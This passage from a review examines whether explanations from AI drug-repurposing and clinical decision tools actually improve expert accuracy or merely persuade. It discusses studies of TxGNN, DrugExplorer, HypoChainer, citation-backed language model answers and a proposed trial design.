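| Trust | Readers say how far they would rely on the system | They would use it, whether or not they should |
| Confidence | Readers rate how sure they are of their own decision | They feel surer, rightly or wrongly |
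| Time | The software times each decision | Readers decide faster |
| Accuracy | Researchers compare the decisions with known answers | Readers decide better, if some of the predictions were wrong |

Many studies measure only which explanations people prefer. In *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, two life sciences graduates rated their satisfaction with ten explanations from REx and ten from MINERVA, and REx was rated higher all ten times. These ratings don't show whether the explanations would have helped the graduates reject a bad drug.

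Accuracy is the outcome that matters, but researchers have to report it separately for right and wrong predictions. These invented figures show why:

| What the expert sees | Accepts drugs that work | Accepts drugs that don't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| An explanation that helps | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| An explanation that only persuades | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

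The persuasive explanation makes the expert more likely to accept any candidate, whether or not it works. In a study that included only working drugs, it would look as good as the helpful explanation. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. If three quarters of the candidates work, the persuasive explanation raises accuracy from 55% to 65%, but only because most of the additional candidates the expert accepts happen to work.

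### TxGNN's paths

The best-known test of path explanations involves TxGNN, a system that ranks existing drugs for 17,080 diseases, most of which have no approved treatment (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024, *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*). A graph neural network produces embeddings for drugs and diseases, using information from similar diseases when little is known about a disease. A separate explainer then learns which edges it can drop without changing the predictions much. It gives each edge a score from 0 to 1 and builds paths from the high-scoring ones.

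The explainer is fairly faithful by this measure. TxGNN's performance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.890 to 0.886 when it used only the 15% of edges that scored above 0.5, and to 0.628 when it used only the other 85%.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, tested whether such paths help people. Their tool, DrugExplorer, displays the paths and groups similar ones together. Five physicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists each assessed 16 predictions, of which 12 were right and 4 wrong. They saw four predictions in each of these conditions:

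| What participants saw | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 79% | 3.5 | 58 seconds |
| A subgraph of connected entities | 67% | 3.2 | about 92 seconds |
| Important neighbours of the drug and the disease | 54% | 2.7 | about 92 seconds |
| Only the model's confidence score | 54% | 2.4 | 18 seconds |

Huang's 2024 paper reports relative gains of 46% in accuracy and 49% in confidence, which match the differences between the first and last rows. The participants and the number of predictions also match, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

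Paths clearly beat the score alone and the display of neighbours, but their only statistically significant advantage over the subgraphs was the time saved. Extra time alone can't explain the better accuracy, because participants spent even longer on the neighbours and did no better than with the score alone. But the study doesn't show that paths helped them catch errors. Each condition had 48 judgements. If a quarter of these concerned wrong predictions, as in the full set, someone who agreed with everything would have been right 36 times. Participants were right 38 times with paths and 26 times with the score alone. They could have reached 38 by accepting all 36 right predictions and rejecting only 2 of the 12 wrong ones, or by rejecting all 12 wrong ones and accepting 26 right ones. Neither paper's main text shows which happened. Huang and colleagues report that explanations made participants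 more confident about right predictions, but the change in confidence about wrong ones would have been more informative.

Wang and colleagues saw no blind trust in the explanations. All the participants said they consulted their own knowledge first. But when they didn't know the drug or the disease, they relied on the explanation's plausibility, judging whether it looked biologically relevant. Experts will lack that knowledge more often when hypotheses are new.

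The interviews also show why preference is a poor guide to usefulness. During the tutorial, one participant thought the subgraphs were much better than the other displays. After assessing real predictions, the same participant found that the paths gave the same information more directly.

### HypoChainer and molIEreVIS

*HypoChainer* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds a language model that answers questions about the graph evidence. A researcher can ask it to explain a step in a path, suggest a hypothesis or look for flaws in a chain of hypotheses. A retrieval tool then searches the graph and the predictions for supporting evidence.

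Twelve graduate students had 90 minutes to find drug predictions for haemophilia B, a disease they knew nothing about. They succeeded if they found at least three of five reference predictions while retrieving fewer than 300 in total. Four of the six students with the full system succeeded, compared with two of the six with a simpler version. If the two versions were equally good, the full system would still have a lead at least this large more than one time in four. Both groups also had a language model, so the study doesn't compare explanations with no explanations. The limit of 300 discouraged indiscriminate searching, but the task didn't require students to reject a wrong prediction that came with a convincing path.

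A case study in the same paper shows both the benefit and the risk. Two drug researchers noticed that many of the drugs predicted for Huntington's disease would relieve its symptoms rather than slow it down, a useful distinction. They then found KGML-xDTD's path from entinostat to the disease and proposed combining drugs of the same type as entinostat with three that treat symptoms, but nobody tested this proposal. Since KGML-xDTD doesn't use its paths to make predictions, the path could not explain why the model had rated entinostat highly.

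In *molIEreVIS*, Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) worked with the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim on a tool that shows the evidence behind the company's ranking of new uses for drugs. The ranking combines genetics, gene activity, protein data and published papers. Users can then look for supporting paths in PrimeKG. Three of the company's experts each used the tool for about 70 minutes while thinking aloud, and all three said it would be a valuable addition to their work.

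This study didn't measure accuracy or give the experts any wrong candidates to catch. One participant looked up a disease that had ranked low, found long paths with negative relations, and wasn't surprised. That shows only that the tool's output matched what the participant already thought. Like the interviews about VeriLLMed, the sessions are good evidence about usability, but not about whether the tool improves decisions.

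### When the advice is wrong

Medicine has better experiments on this question, because researchers can deliberately give clinicians wrong advice. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had 457 clinicians diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without advice, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw a heat map of what the model had relied on, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, cites this result as a warning about overreliance.

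Experience only partly protects people from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a simulated test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust them.

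Explanations often add little, even when the AI's advice is good. In an experiment that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates as relatively reliable, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

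He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested false explanations directly in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI-recommended dose, and finally with an explanation listing the main factors behind that dose. Their average error fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89, but the last improvement was not significant. Their confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then to 8.49.

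In another test with ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that factors were paired with the wrong effects. The benefit, measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. Clinicians were therefore reading the explanations, not just noticing they were there. But the shuffled explanations contradicted medical knowledge by design, so the test doesn't show what happens when a false explanation looks right. The researchers had also adjusted the genuine explanations to agree with medical knowledge without changing the model that chose the dose, which could hide cases where the model relied on something odd.

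Written reasoning from language models has similar problems. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which such explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a test in which models' suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that benefit, and adding a chain of thought didn't restore it.

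### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied citations by having 46 physicians answer dermatology questions. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

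They then separated help from persuasion with two measures. The first is how often physicians switched to the right answer when they were wrong and the model was right. The second is how often physicians who had the right answer kept that answer when the model was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%.

| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to the right answer | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
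| None supports the model's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supports it | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer about two thirds of the time. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign support at random. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it in a source, and the sources may have disagreed on some questions. No group saw the model's answers without citations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the sources.

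Explanations can still help people reject bad advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites a test of psychiatric prescribing in which explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor advice. The effect probably depends on whether an explanation contains something the reader can recognise as wrong.

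### From clinicians to researchers

Unlike the clinicians in these experiments, researchers can spend days on a hypothesis, ask colleagues and read the original papers. They can also run an experiment, which should eventually show that a persuasive but false explanation is wrong.

But experiments are slow. One cancer researcher whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed said that testing a pair of genes takes about six months. Each false hypothesis a laboratory tests also takes the place of one that might have been true. Reading the sources isn't a complete safeguard either, since the physicians in Chanda's study had to judge every source before giving their final answer.

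Most new hypotheses are also wrong, which makes persuasion more harmful. Suppose a model recommends 100 drugs, only 5 of which work, and an expert alone would judge 70% of each kind correctly. The expert would reject about 67 of the 95 that don't work. If every recommendation seemed to have a supporting citation, and the expert changed answers as often as the physicians did, the expert would keep only about 23 of those 67 rejections and accept about one more drug that works. Nobody has measured these rates for researchers, who may well be more sceptical. Still, a tool that improves accuracy on exam questions could reduce it when experts judge new hypotheses.

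### What experts ask for

Experts in several of these studies wanted the evidence behind each edge. Five of DrugExplorer's participants asked for more biomedical detail. One said a path through a shared pathway could be strong evidence, but only with information on how the protein takes part in that pathway. A researcher interviewed for HypoChainer suspected that two genes do quite different things, although the graph links both to cell differentiation with the same label. Experts using molIEreVIS spent most of their free time with the tool on the underlying evidence, and liked the abstracts with the relevant passages highlighted. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) similarly reports that physicians were often sceptical of language models because they couldn't see how the models had obtained their evidence.

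The display can also mislead. DrugExplorer draws an edge thicker if it mattered more to the prediction, but a reader can easily take a thick line for a strong biological effect. Three participants said that such differences between the explanation and the real biology could be confusing.

These explanations often omit evidence against a hypothesis. The pipeline behind molIEreVIS gives each type of evidence a score from −1 to 1, where negative scores count against the hypothesis. One expert said supporting and opposing evidence were harder to tell apart in the company's usual reviews. For a drug mechanism already known to treat psoriasis, a small amount of opposing evidence from gene activity almost cancelled a larger amount of supporting evidence because of how the pipeline scaled the two. The tool showed this cancellation, which the final score alone would have hidden.

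Many paths also don't show whether a drug would help or harm patients. TxGNN ranked the sedative zolpidem first for Kleefstra syndrome, a rare developmental disorder, with a path through one of the drug's targets, the gene *GABRG2*. Huang and colleagues point to reports that zolpidem can stimulate some patients with brain injuries, even though a sedative seems a poor choice for patients whose brains are underactive. But the path would look the same if the drug made patients with Kleefstra syndrome worse. DrugExplorer showed paths from orphenadrine to Alzheimer's disease, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge reports that patients with Alzheimer's should avoid drugs of this type.

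A reader would also need to see the rival paths that the program discarded. Showing all of them doesn't work, because PrimeKG can return thousands of shortest paths for one query. Two of the three molIEreVIS experts found the tool's display of paths overloaded, and one of them wanted to compare the evidence for two diseases side by side. A display could perhaps show the best path, the best alternative through different proteins, and the strongest finding against the hypothesis.

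### A trial that could settle the question

The trial would need drugs that the experts don't recognise but whose clinical trial results are known. Half would have succeeded and half would have failed, and both halves would have about the same number of papers and graph edges.

Each expert would rank three sets of 20 drugs and mark the ones worth testing. One set would come with real explanations, one with shuffled explanations and one with none. The conditions would rotate across experts, so that every drug appeared in all three. The researchers would shuffle explanations by exchanging intermediates between similar drugs, and other experts would check that the shuffled versions read as well as the originals. All the experts would have the same amount of time and the same access to published papers.

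| Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Experts separate successes from failures best with real explanations | The content of the explanations helps |
| Experts accept more successes and more failures with either kind | Explanations persuade |
| Experts do equally well with real and shuffled explanations, and worse with none | Having an explanation makes them think harder, whatever it contains |
| Experts do equally well in all three conditions | They rely on their own knowledge |

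Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 290 judgements of failed drugs in each condition to tell whether explanations reduce the share that experts accept from 30% to 20%. Thirty experts who each judged ten failed drugs per condition would provide 300, but the trial would need more than that because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. DrugExplorer's test had about 12 judgements of wrong predictions per condition.
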